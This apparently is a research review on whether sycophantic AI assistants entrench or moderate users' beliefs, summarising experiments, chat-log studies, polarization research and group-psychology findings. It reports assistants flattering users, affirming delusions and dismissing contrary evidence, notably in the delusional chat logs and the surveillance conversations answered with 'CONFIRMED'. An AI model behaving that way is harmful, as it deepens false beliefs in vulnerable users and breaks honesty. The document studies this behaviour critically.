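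In a survey of 249 researchers, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push choices in these tasks further apart. Only 10 per cent predicted a moderating effect at least as large as the one in the experiment. Respondents read a definition of sycophancy before making their forecasts and were told to assume the assistant was sycophantic, which may have led them to think more about it agreeing with users than about the information it gives them.

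### Why choices became more moderate

Conlon and Schwardmann think that the information in the replies outweighed the agreement. One reason could be that people have already thought of the arguments for their own side. Suppose there are five good arguments for investing in a stock fund and five against. A user who leans towards investing has thought of four for and one against. If the assistant picks three for and two against, on average 0.6 of the supporting arguments and 1.6 of the opposing ones will be new to her, so a reply that mostly agrees with her gives her more reason to hold back. If it picks four for and one against, an average of 0.8 arguments on each side will be new. In these invented replies, 60 and 80 per cent of the arguments support investing, close to the shares in the experiment.

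This account is a conjecture, because nobody recorded which arguments participants had already considered. But the gain in accuracy shows that the default chats were informative, at least in the seven tasks with a correct answer. People who misunderstood a task at first, and so had more to learn, moderated their choices more (0.36 SD, against 0.19 SD for the others), but that difference could be due to chance. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did, which fits Rathje and colleagues' results on one-sided facts.

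The researchers also considered several rival explanations:

- **Backlash.** If obvious flattery made people rethink, the more sycophantic version should have moderated choices more. It moderated them less.
- **Random choices.** A chat that merely confused people would narrow the gap in some tasks, but it wouldn't make their answers more accurate.
- **More time to think.** Both kinds of chat took three minutes and only the default one narrowed the gap, so the content must matter. Time could still contribute, however. Extra thought might moderate choices in both groups, with the prompted agreement then cancelling the effect. Tasks on which people spent longer showed no larger effect, which counts against this, but a group that thought alone for three minutes would be a better test.

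Another possibility is that the assistant simply tends to suggest compromises. In one published transcript, a participant could put up to $3 into a fund that the experimenters would multiply by 1.2 and split among three people. The participant was inclined to contribute little. The assistant suggested 40 to 50 per cent as a middle ground, then worked out that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the contributor. The participant put in $1.61. This was more moderate than the participant's first inclination, but better only for someone who cared enough about the other two people's money. An assistant that suggested a middle amount to everyone would narrow the gap in such tasks even if users learned nothing.

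Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that mild flattery may make people more open to objections, or that users may have learned to discount an assistant's agreement. They did not test the flattery explanation. People who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI moderated their choices about as much as everyone else, which suggests that conscious discounting wasn't the main cause.

### Other assistants and users' preferences

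Assistants that are more sycophantic than the one in the experiment might not moderate choices. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the experiment's default version, and none was as sycophantic as the prompted version. Models released since 2024 showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

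Nobody made decisions with those 54 models, though, so their moderating effect is inferred from their first replies. The comparison covers only these 30 problems.

Users did not prefer the version prompted to be more sycophantic. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they agree with Naveed and Fain's finding that extra sycophancy didn't make an assistant more popular. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a version franker than the default, so their results don't show whether people would accept one.

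The gap narrowed by 0.26 SD among people who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.10 SD among the rest, so heavy users do not appear to have been easier to flatter. They may be better at getting useful information from a chat, or they may take the assistant's advice more readily.

### An assistant compared with a human adviser

Cheng and colleagues' Reddit baseline does not show how agreeable a person would be in the assistant's place. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, told participants that they might win £97 in a lottery and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. One group first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, another with a fellow participant, and a third decided alone. About 150 of the 572 participants served as the human advisers.

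The assistant affirmed the user's plan, openly or by building on it, in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. Assistants seem to be more agreeable than ordinary strangers too. But human advisers challenged the plan in only 3 per cent of conversations and took no position in about half, while the assistant never challenged it. If we exclude conversations in which the adviser took no position, as Cheng and colleagues' approval rate did, humans affirmed the plan in about 94 per cent of the rest and the assistant in all of them.

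Human advisers wrote an average of 65 words per conversation and the assistant wrote 525, so many of the advisers may just have made little effort. The result shows that the assistant gave approval more freely, but it gives little reason to think that a stranger would have told the user she was wrong.

People rated the assistant's trustworthiness at 5.64 on a seven-point scale and the human advisers' at 4.35, and found its advice more convincing and of higher quality. Only 64 per cent of those with a human adviser believed that they were talking to a human, but the main results were the same among those who did. Their donations, however, did not differ reliably:

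| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Human | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

A non-significant result does not show that there is no difference, so Maier and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which here measure how much better the data fit "no difference" than a range of plausible differences. The factor was 5.92 for a human adviser compared with no adviser, 5.21 for the assistant compared with a human, and only 2.37 for the assistant compared with no adviser. Someone who started with even odds should end up 86, 84 and 70 per cent sure, respectively, that there is no difference.

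These results are weakest on the most important question, whether consulting an assistant changes what people do. The intervals in the table imply that the assistant could have lowered the average donation by about £10, a third of what people gave without advice, or raised it by about £1. The study therefore doesn't rule out an effect that would matter a great deal to a charity.

An average can also stay the same when people move in opposite directions. The people who decided alone never stated an initial preference, so the study can't compare the groups on Conlon and Schwardmann's measure, and it neither confirms nor contradicts their finding.

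Maier and colleagues suggest that donations were similar because the assistant and the human advisers recommended similar amounts. When advisers named an amount, the assistant's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The assistant had evidently adapted to the people it was advising, because when the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for its own decision, without a user to talk to, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The similar recommendations could explain why the two kinds of adviser had similar effects, but not why neither raised donations towards the suggested amounts, which were higher than the average donation without advice.

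### Conversations designed to change minds

An assistant can have much larger effects when researchers set it up to disagree. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, answer people's conspiracy theories with counterarguments tailored to each person. The conversations durably reduced belief in the theories. This shows that people with firm and unusual beliefs can accept correction from an assistant. It doesn't show whether a default assistant, which nobody has asked to argue with them, would correct them at all.

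Disagreement can moderate political views too. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Chatbots argued against some participants' most polarized views on subjects such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. Afterwards, these participants held less extreme views than people who had chatted about a non-political topic. The counterarguments still worked when the chatbot also asked questions and acknowledged other positions, and participants then felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, which the counterarguments alone did not achieve.

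Who supplies the opposing arguments also matters. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, assigned 527 Americans to argue either for their own view or against it. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other side, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Based on experience with classroom debates, the researchers expected playing devil's advocate to moderate people more. Instead, people who defended their own view against the chatbot moved about 0.2 SD further towards the opposite opinion, and their feelings about the two camps also grew more alike.

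This is probably because devil's advocates spent the conversation reading the chatbot's case for what they already believed. People who defended their own view read the case against it, and they moved 0.43 SD further than people who defended their own view in an essay. That estimate is based on very few essay writers, and across both kinds of assignment the chatbot had no reliable advantage over essays in reducing hostility. Still, the pattern suggests an easy exercise in which a user asks the assistant to take the other side and then tries to defend her own.

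People can come to feel better about their political opponents even when nobody changes their mind. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The chatbot posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, a difference that averaged 47.5 points before the conversation.

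Compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed with them, talking to an opponent who agreed with them reduced this difference by 5.3 points, mostly because people warmed to the other party. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because people cooled towards their own side, which counts as less polarization but isn't clearly an improvement. Participants' positions on the issue did not change, and at least four weeks later the differences in warmth had disappeared. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show the effect of any of these conversations compared with no conversation.

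### Persuasion and flattery in the same conversation

An assistant that flatters everyone can persuade users who disagree with it only if sycophancy does not always strengthen their views. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery and argument combine in spoken conversations of about ten minutes with GPT-4o. Before and after, the 616 British participants rated feminism from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). One group talked to an assistant that maintained that feminism had not gone far enough, another to one that maintained the opposite, and a third to one with no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views aloud.

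Compared with the control group, the first assistant moved opinions by 0.96 points and the second by 0.38, each towards its assigned position. The assistant without a position moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough", with a stronger effect on people who thought feminism had gone too far. The researchers estimated that two people who started six points apart would end up about 0.7 points closer than they would have without the conversation. A gap can therefore narrow because a model draws one camp towards the other. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, both camps moved by similar amounts on average, so a one-sided pull is unlikely to explain the overall result, though it might explain the results of some individual tasks.

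A language model that rated the transcripts found sycophancy in 98 per cent of conversations without an assigned position and 87 per cent of those with one. After sycophantic conversations, users felt better, felt they agreed more with the assistant, and found it more persuasive. Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and actual opinion change, and conclude that argument changes users' opinions while flattery affects how they feel about the conversation.

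The data support the claim about argument better than the claim about flattery. The researchers assigned the assistants' positions at random, so the positions caused the shifts in opinion, even though nearly all the conversations were sycophantic. But they didn't assign flattery at random, and few conversations lacked it. The estimated link between flattery and users' opinions was −0.05 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, which is larger than the effect of the assistant without a position. Flattery should also push supporters and critics of feminism in opposite directions, so its average effect could be zero even if it entrenched everyone. A better test is whether people's initial opinions persisted more strongly after sycophantic conversations. They persisted slightly less, but that difference could also be due to chance.

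The wording of a correction affects how far people's beliefs move, even when they read only a single AI reply. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read one AI reply about each, and rate it again. The researchers distinguished a belief switch, in which a person crosses the midpoint of the scale, from a belief shift, which is any movement toward or away from the AI's position. A drop from 70 to 55 after a critical reply, for example, counts only as a shift.

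Detailed replies in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident replies also shifted beliefs but caused fewer switches. People moved away from the AI's position in surprisingly many cases, often because they had misread which side the reply supported. Apparent resistance to a correction may therefore be a misunderstanding, and assistants that soften their disagreement too much could make this more common.

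### Why some experiments find entrenchment

The experiments that seem to contradict each other used different assistants, comparison groups and outcomes:

| Experiment | Assistant | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, real quarrels | Approving version | Disapproving version | Feeling in the right | About 1 point higher out of 7 |
| Rathje and colleagues, gun control | Told to validate | Chat about pets | Extremity of opinion | 2.7 percentage points higher |
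| Rathje and colleagues, gun control | Default | Chat about pets | Extremity of opinion | No significant change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to support the leaning | No chat | Gap between choices | No significant change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | No chat | Gap between choices | 0.22 SD narrower |
| Maier and colleagues | Default | No chat | Average donation | No significant change |

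**Comparison group.** Conlon and Schwardmann's data show how much it matters to include a group that doesn't chat with an assistant. The gap between choices was 0.18 SD wider after a chat with the assistant prompted to be sycophantic than after a chat with the default one. Without the no-chat group, they could have reported that sycophancy polarizes people's choices. Including it showed that the default assistant moderated choices and that the added sycophancy removed this benefit. Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no such group.

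**Default or prompted model.** In the table, entrenchment appears only where researchers controlled how approving the assistant was. Default assistants might still entrench users' views, because Cheng and colleagues' approving version was about as agreeable as commercial ones. An ordinary assistant may already be as agreeable about quarrels as a prompted one is about investments. In the 2-4-6 experiment, a default model left people slightly surer of wrong guesses, perhaps because its examples contained too little information to outweigh its agreement.

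**Ratings or choices.** Assistants prompted to be sycophantic made Conlon and Schwardmann's participants more confident in their leanings but did not change what they chose. The same people gave both answers after the same chats, so studies can disagree simply because one measures confidence and another measures choices. The two measures may differ because choices usually affected participants' pay and confidence ratings did not, or because a rating can show a change too small to alter a decision. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly varying whether the same choice is paid or hypothetical.

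**Personal quarrel or general problem.** No experiment in the table has compared these two kinds of question using the same assistant and a control group that had no chat. The nearest evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. On these tasks, the default model narrowed the gap by only 0.07 SD, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.21 to an increase of 0.07. The difference from the other tasks could be due to chance, and sharing $3 with a stranger doesn't threaten people's self-image the way a quarrel with a friend does. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

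Another reason to expect a difference is that an assistant may know more than the user about stock funds, but not about her own quarrel. The experiment also gave participants a ready-made opening message that described each problem neutrally, and they sent it unedited in 86 per cent of chats, whereas Nora worded her question in her own favour.

To test this, researchers could ask people about their recent quarrels. One group would consult a default assistant, another would think alone for the same length of time, and a third would consult the assistant after pasting in the other person's messages. If missing information is the problem, the third group should become less sure that they were right than the people who gave the assistant only their own account.

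## What happens over long and repeated use?

Most experiments on belief change last a few minutes, but people use assistants for months or years. A small effect could fade before the next conversation or grow with each one. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested one way it could grow. People's slightly biased judgements shape an algorithm, which becomes more biased than they are and then shapes other people's judgements. The study had 1,401 participants, but none of its main experiments involved a chatbot.

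### How a slight bias grows

The first experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were in fact sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. Shown 300 new groups, it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.
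3. Fifty new people judged 300 groups. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own.

Before the third stage, the new participants had judged faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. When they worked with the network, the share of "more sad" among their first answers rose from 50.7 per cent in the first of six blocks to 61.4 per cent in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying its answers.

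The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the answers were pure guesses, 53 per cent of them "more sad", a program that always outputs "more sad" would match 53 per cent of them, while one that outputs it at random 53 per cent of the time would match only about 50 per cent. Training would favour the first program because it matches more answers. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers of this kind, it labelled every group sad. When they trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points.

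The network judged 66 per cent of the new groups correctly, and the people whose answers had trained it judged 63 per cent of theirs correctly. Someone who learned from it could therefore have become both more biased and slightly more accurate. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that it may be perfectly rational for people to learn from a system they believe is better.

They also ran the experiment with people in place of the network. Participants who had studied the first group's answers did not exaggerate the bias significantly when they judged new faces, and their answers then went to the third-stage participants. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about where the answers came from:

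| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" first answers (points) | Changed their answer after a disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 32.7 |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 | 16.8 |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 31.8 |
| People | Another person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11.3 |

The label had a large effect on whether people immediately deferred, but the bias they picked up depended on both the label and the answers themselves. In Cheng and colleagues' study of imagined quarrels, by contrast, telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't significantly change its influence. Perhaps people expect a computer to be better than they are at averaging 12 faces in half a second, but not at judging a quarrel.

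An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. Their average error was 15.0 points when they worked alone and 13.5 when they worked with an algorithm that was always right. When they worked with an algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points, their own estimates became about 2 points more biased. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equally large effects from both. Participants saw the algorithm's answer after giving each of their own, so the accurate algorithm showed them the correct answer every time. Users of an assistant rarely get such feedback.

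The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the images showed white men, although men of all races make up only 44 per cent of financial managers in the United States. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at the generated images three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and then chose again. They picked the white man in 32.4 per cent of cases before seeing the images and 38.2 per cent after. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. Participants made their second choices soon after seeing the images, and Glickman and Sharot say that more research is needed to establish how long such effects last.

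The researchers also ran the loop only once, without training a second network on the third-stage answers, so they haven't shown that the bias keeps growing from round to round. Participants made repeated judgements beside an algorithm that ignored their opinions and pulled everyone in the same direction, whereas a sycophantic assistant would pull people with opposite views in opposite directions. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an AI system can spread a common bias to many people than that it strengthens each person's own.

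### Logs of delusional conversations

Records of real use cover much longer periods. Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by using chatbots, according to them or their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages, including 121,415 from one person's logs. The researchers found participants through a public survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. They left out logs without signs of delusion. Where they knew the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and sometimes GPT-5.

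In one log, a conversation about physics led a user to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future. The idea rested on the assistant's mistaken explanation. When the user decided to notify space agencies, the assistant flattered them for it. Another user sensibly showed the assistant articles that contradicted their shared theory that AI is sentient, but the assistant dismissed the articles.

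The team read samples of the logs, defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or an assistant claiming to have feelings, and had Gemini 3 Flash label every message. Seven people then checked a sample of 20 messages for each kind, with three of them rating each message. The table gives the results for sycophantic behaviour, averaged over the 19 users:

| What the assistant does | Share of its messages (%) | Labels confirmed by most of the human raters |
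|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user's views | 65.0 | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5 | 4 of 13 |
| Restates what the user said to show understanding | 36.3 | 3 of 9 |
| Claims to understand or support the user as others don't | 7.7 | 7 of 11 |
| Says that other people admire the user | 3.6 | 0 of 2 |
| Dismisses evidence against the favoured story | 2.7 | None in the sample |

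The figure for affirmation is fairly reliable, but the others are much less so. Human raters confirmed only 4 of the 13 "grand significance" labels they checked. If that rate held throughout, the true share would be about 12 per cent. But 13 messages are too few to be sure, and Moore and colleagues think the raters got at least one of the disputed messages wrong. Restating what someone said isn't necessarily sycophantic, since good listeners do it too.

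The logs don't include users who did not become delusional for comparison. An assistant that affirms the user in 65 per cent of its messages may do the same for everyone. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments, the default assistant flattered people in nearly all tasks, but their choices became more moderate. The researchers selected logs that contained delusions, so the logs can show what such conversations are like, but not how common they are or whether the flattery caused the delusions.

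Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages in these logs to study who influenced whom. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the earlier messages that did. Each earlier message adds to the logarithm of the odds, and its effect fades with every turn:

| Influence of a delusional message | Initial strength | Turns until it halves |
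|---|---|---|
| User's message on the assistant | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Assistant's message on the user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Assistant's message on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User's message on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusion strongly influences the assistant at first, but this influence soon fades. After about two turns, an assistant's message influences the user more than a user's message influences the assistant. The assistant's earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence, which was on its own later messages. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Chandra and colleagues' simulated assistant lacks this effect because it responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced.

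If the assistant's consistency with itself helps keep a delusion going, starting a new conversation might work better than arguing in the old one. Stored memory or the user could undo that benefit. One person in the logs asked the assistant for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several new conversations.

The model fits the logs much better when it includes the assistant's influence on the user. Mehta and colleagues point out that this is evidence that the assistant's messages help predict the user's, but does not prove that the assistant influenced the user. When two speakers spend an hour on the same theory, each one's messages will help predict the other's even if neither persuades the other. The labelling may also have exaggerated the link. The language model that labelled each message also read the three before it, so a delusional reply from the assistant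 could have made the user's next message look more delusional. An experiment would give a clearer answer, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

### Distorted beliefs in ordinary use

To find out how often assistants encourage false beliefs, researchers need conversations that weren't chosen for being harmful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60 per cent were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Sharma and McCain, two of the paper's four authors, listed Anthropic, which makes Claude, as their affiliation.

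To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. A small model first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe". One scale measured "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs. The model rated a conversation "severe" on this scale if the assistant confirmed a delusion or invented information. It also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. Finally, a program grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

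Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily at that rate. About one in 2,100 conversations (0.048 per cent) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. The researchers also rated two other problems, users handing moral judgements to the assistant and users handing it personal decisions. At least one of the three problems reached a moderate or severe level in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

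In the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed. The second most common was unwarranted precision about things nobody could know. The assistant seldom invented facts. The most common subject was what another person thinks or feels. Nora's theory that Paul only cares about money is an example, since an assistant that has never heard from Paul cannot confirm it.

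Users played a large part in this. Most asked for confirmation and built on it once they had it, and few tested the belief against other evidence. In one group of conversations, people began by suspecting that someone was watching them. The assistant answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and over 30 to 50 or more exchanges the suspicion grew into a belief in a conspiracy of relatives, colleagues and government agencies.

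Most of the conversations that could distort beliefs escalated like this, but selection may explain part of the pattern. A conversation that ends in an elaborate conspiracy theory will receive a high rating and will seem, in hindsight, to have escalated. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was abusive, were selected in a similar way and mostly stayed stable. The evidence is also indirect, since Claude judged escalation from summaries of groups of conversations instead of rating each conversation turn by turn.

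Automated ratings are least reliable for rare events. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 contains a severe distortion, and the classifier catches all of these but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. About half of its flags would then be false. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that would include a "moderate" conversation rated "severe". The classifier can also miss cases. Someone who acts on a false belief may never return to the conversation and say so, and the researchers couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next. They therefore warn against treating their rates as precise.

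Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe problems became more common over that year, even within the riskiest subjects, and especially from about June 2025. The assistant may have changed, users may have become more willing to share personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. These data aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

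Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were less pleased when they regretted acting on advice. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant wrote, then returned with complaints such as "it wasn't me". Nora might regret sending Paul the assistant's draft, but she would have no reason to complain about a false belief while she still held it.

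These ratings suggest that training on users' immediate reactions could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, and 360 invented prompts likely to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest barely changed how often this happened. This result is less alarming than the users' thumbs up suggest, but the preference model also did little to discourage the behaviour.

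### Studies that follow people over time

Chat logs don't record what users believe when they are away from the assistant. To learn that, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. Whether small effects add up depends on how much of each one survives until the next conversation. If every conversation adds the same amount, the effect approaches this level:

long-run effect = effect of one conversation / (1 − share that survives until the next)

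Suppose a weekly conversation makes someone 2 points surer of a view. If the increase fades completely before the next conversation, it never exceeds 2 points. If half of the accumulated increase remains each week, it levels off at 4 points, and if nine tenths remains, at 20. An experiment with a single session and no follow-up can measure the initial 2 points but can't show which of these cases applies.

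Follow-ups of earlier experiments suggest that some effects last much longer than others. In the study by Costello and colleagues, conversations about conspiracy theories durably reduced belief in them, whereas the changes in warmth towards political opponents that Kim and colleagues measured were gone after four weeks. The effect of a tailored argument may last longer than that of a pleasant encounter because people can recall the argument later. However, both studies tested a brief intervention, and neither followed people who kept consulting an assistant about the same subject.

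Other researchers have asked whether people act on advice after the conversation ends. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people reported following an assistant's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. The advice may not have caused what they did, since someone who was already planning to change jobs can truthfully say that she followed advice to do so. Maier and colleagues measured paid donations and found no reliable difference between people with and without an AI adviser. *Tailored to you* also cites work by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, so users don't accept everything they are told.

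Several longer studies measured mood and well-being instead of beliefs. *Living with AI Companions* tells of lower well-being, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* of small benefits, and a month-long trial of almost no lasting effect:

- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use the service, however, and nearly two thirds of the original group didn't return.
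- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, with students. It found statistically significant but very small improvements in loneliness and in the sense of belonging.
- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared assistants that sought a relationship with the user and assistants that avoided one. The first kind made people feel 2.5 percentage points more positive right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank with repetition. After a month, emotional and social health did not differ noticeably between the groups.

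As the last result shows, a reaction can recur after every conversation without having a lasting effect, so long-term effects can't be safely projected from one session. This might not hold for beliefs. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to use an ordinary assistant, a franker one or none for several months, and asking them about the same beliefs each month while they have no access to the assistant.

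### Belief offloading

An assistant could also change how people form beliefs without pushing them towards any particular one. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) names this concern in its title. By analogy with cognitive offloading, belief offloading would mean letting an assistant work out what is true, and perhaps also decide later whether the belief still holds.

Relying on an assistant for one's beliefs is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. Most people believe the earth's core is hot because someone told them, and it would be unreasonable to insist on checking. Reliance is worrying when users could have examined a belief themselves but now hold it only because the assistant supports it. Suppose Nora decides after talking to an assistant that Paul is selfish. A week later she can't say why, and she asks the assistant again whenever a friend disagrees. Researchers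 could look for this by asking people for their reasons without the assistant, giving them new evidence, and recording whether they weigh it themselves or go back to the assistant. They could also have the assistant reverse its answer on a harmless question and see whether users change their belief to match.

Existing studies measure only parts of this. Shaw and Nave counted how often people adopted wrong answers to puzzles, which shows how much they deferred within one session but not whether they went on depending on the assistant. Sharma and colleagues found users who repeatedly asked Claude for moral verdicts and accepted them, but had no record of how those users judged such matters alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* tested people without AI about eight days after they had practised on ten health claims. Those who had seen the AI's answer first did no worse than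 those who had seen the evidence first. That is mildly reassuring about brief practice, but a regular user might put far more than ten claims to an assistant in a year.

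## Do findings about groups apply to one person and one assistant?

Psychologists have studied for decades how groups distort their members' judgement. Writers on AI draw on this research when they call a chatbot an echo chamber or warn of conformity. These findings apply to a private chat only if whatever causes the effect in a group is also present there.

### Five findings about groups

**Conformity.** Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, placed each of 123 male students in a group whose other members were secretly working for Asch. Everyone compared the lengths of lines and called out their answers in turn. In 12 of 18 rounds, the others all named the same wrong line, off by at least three quarters of an inch. The students answered wrongly in 36.8 per cent of those rounds, compared with 0.7 per cent among 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone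 else's. About a quarter of the 123 never went along with the group's wrong answer.

Some people who yielded decided the majority must be right, which psychologists call informational influence. Others knew the right answer but didn't want to stand out, which is normative influence. FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching resource, adds that a single ally can weaken the majority's pressure.

**Group polarization.** In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes*, Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) had French students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they disliked. After the discussions, they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. One explanation is persuasive arguments: members of a like-minded group mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Another is social comparison: people learn where the others stand and shift their views to avoid seeming lukewarm.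 In *Group Polarization*, Isenberg (1986) pooled experiments on both explanations and found average effects, as correlations, of 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison.

**Neglect of unshared information.** Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers scattered that candidate's advantages among the members, fewer than a quarter did, although each group still had all the facts between them. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, and n people know it, then

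chance that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of four people has an independent 30 per cent chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows.

**Information cascades.** In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had people take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each person heard the earlier guesses and privately saw one ball, which indicated the correct urn two times in three. Suppose the first two people guess urn A, and the third draws a ball that indicates B. The odds are still 2 × 2 / 2, or 2 to 1, for A, so she should say A. Everyone after her should also say A, whatever they draw, so nobody can learn from their guesses what their balls showed. Such a cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses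 made one possible.

The first two people will both be right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine. If they disagree, their guesses cancel out and the process starts again. A cascade among people who reason this way is therefore wrong one time in five, however many people join it.

**Online echo chambers.** People tend to follow sources that share their views. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, found that the median American user got slightly more than half of their feed content from such sources. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers cut this content by about a third for some of the 23,377 users in their experiment. The cut had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes.

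Other changes to a feed do have an effect. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) showed X users more or fewer hostile political posts for ten days. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points out of 100. Experiments of this length can't undo years of use, and they change only a few people's feeds. Still, they give little support to the idea that reading one's own side is enough to make people extreme.

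### What a private chat can supply

| Finding | What produces it among people | What a private chat offers |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Several apparently independent voices, and an answer given in front of them | One voice and no audience |
| Group polarization | One-sided arguments, and comparison with like-minded people | Arguments, but nobody to compare oneself with |
| Neglect of unshared information | Many people who can repeat what everyone knows, and few who can mention the rest | No crowd, but facts that only the user can mention |
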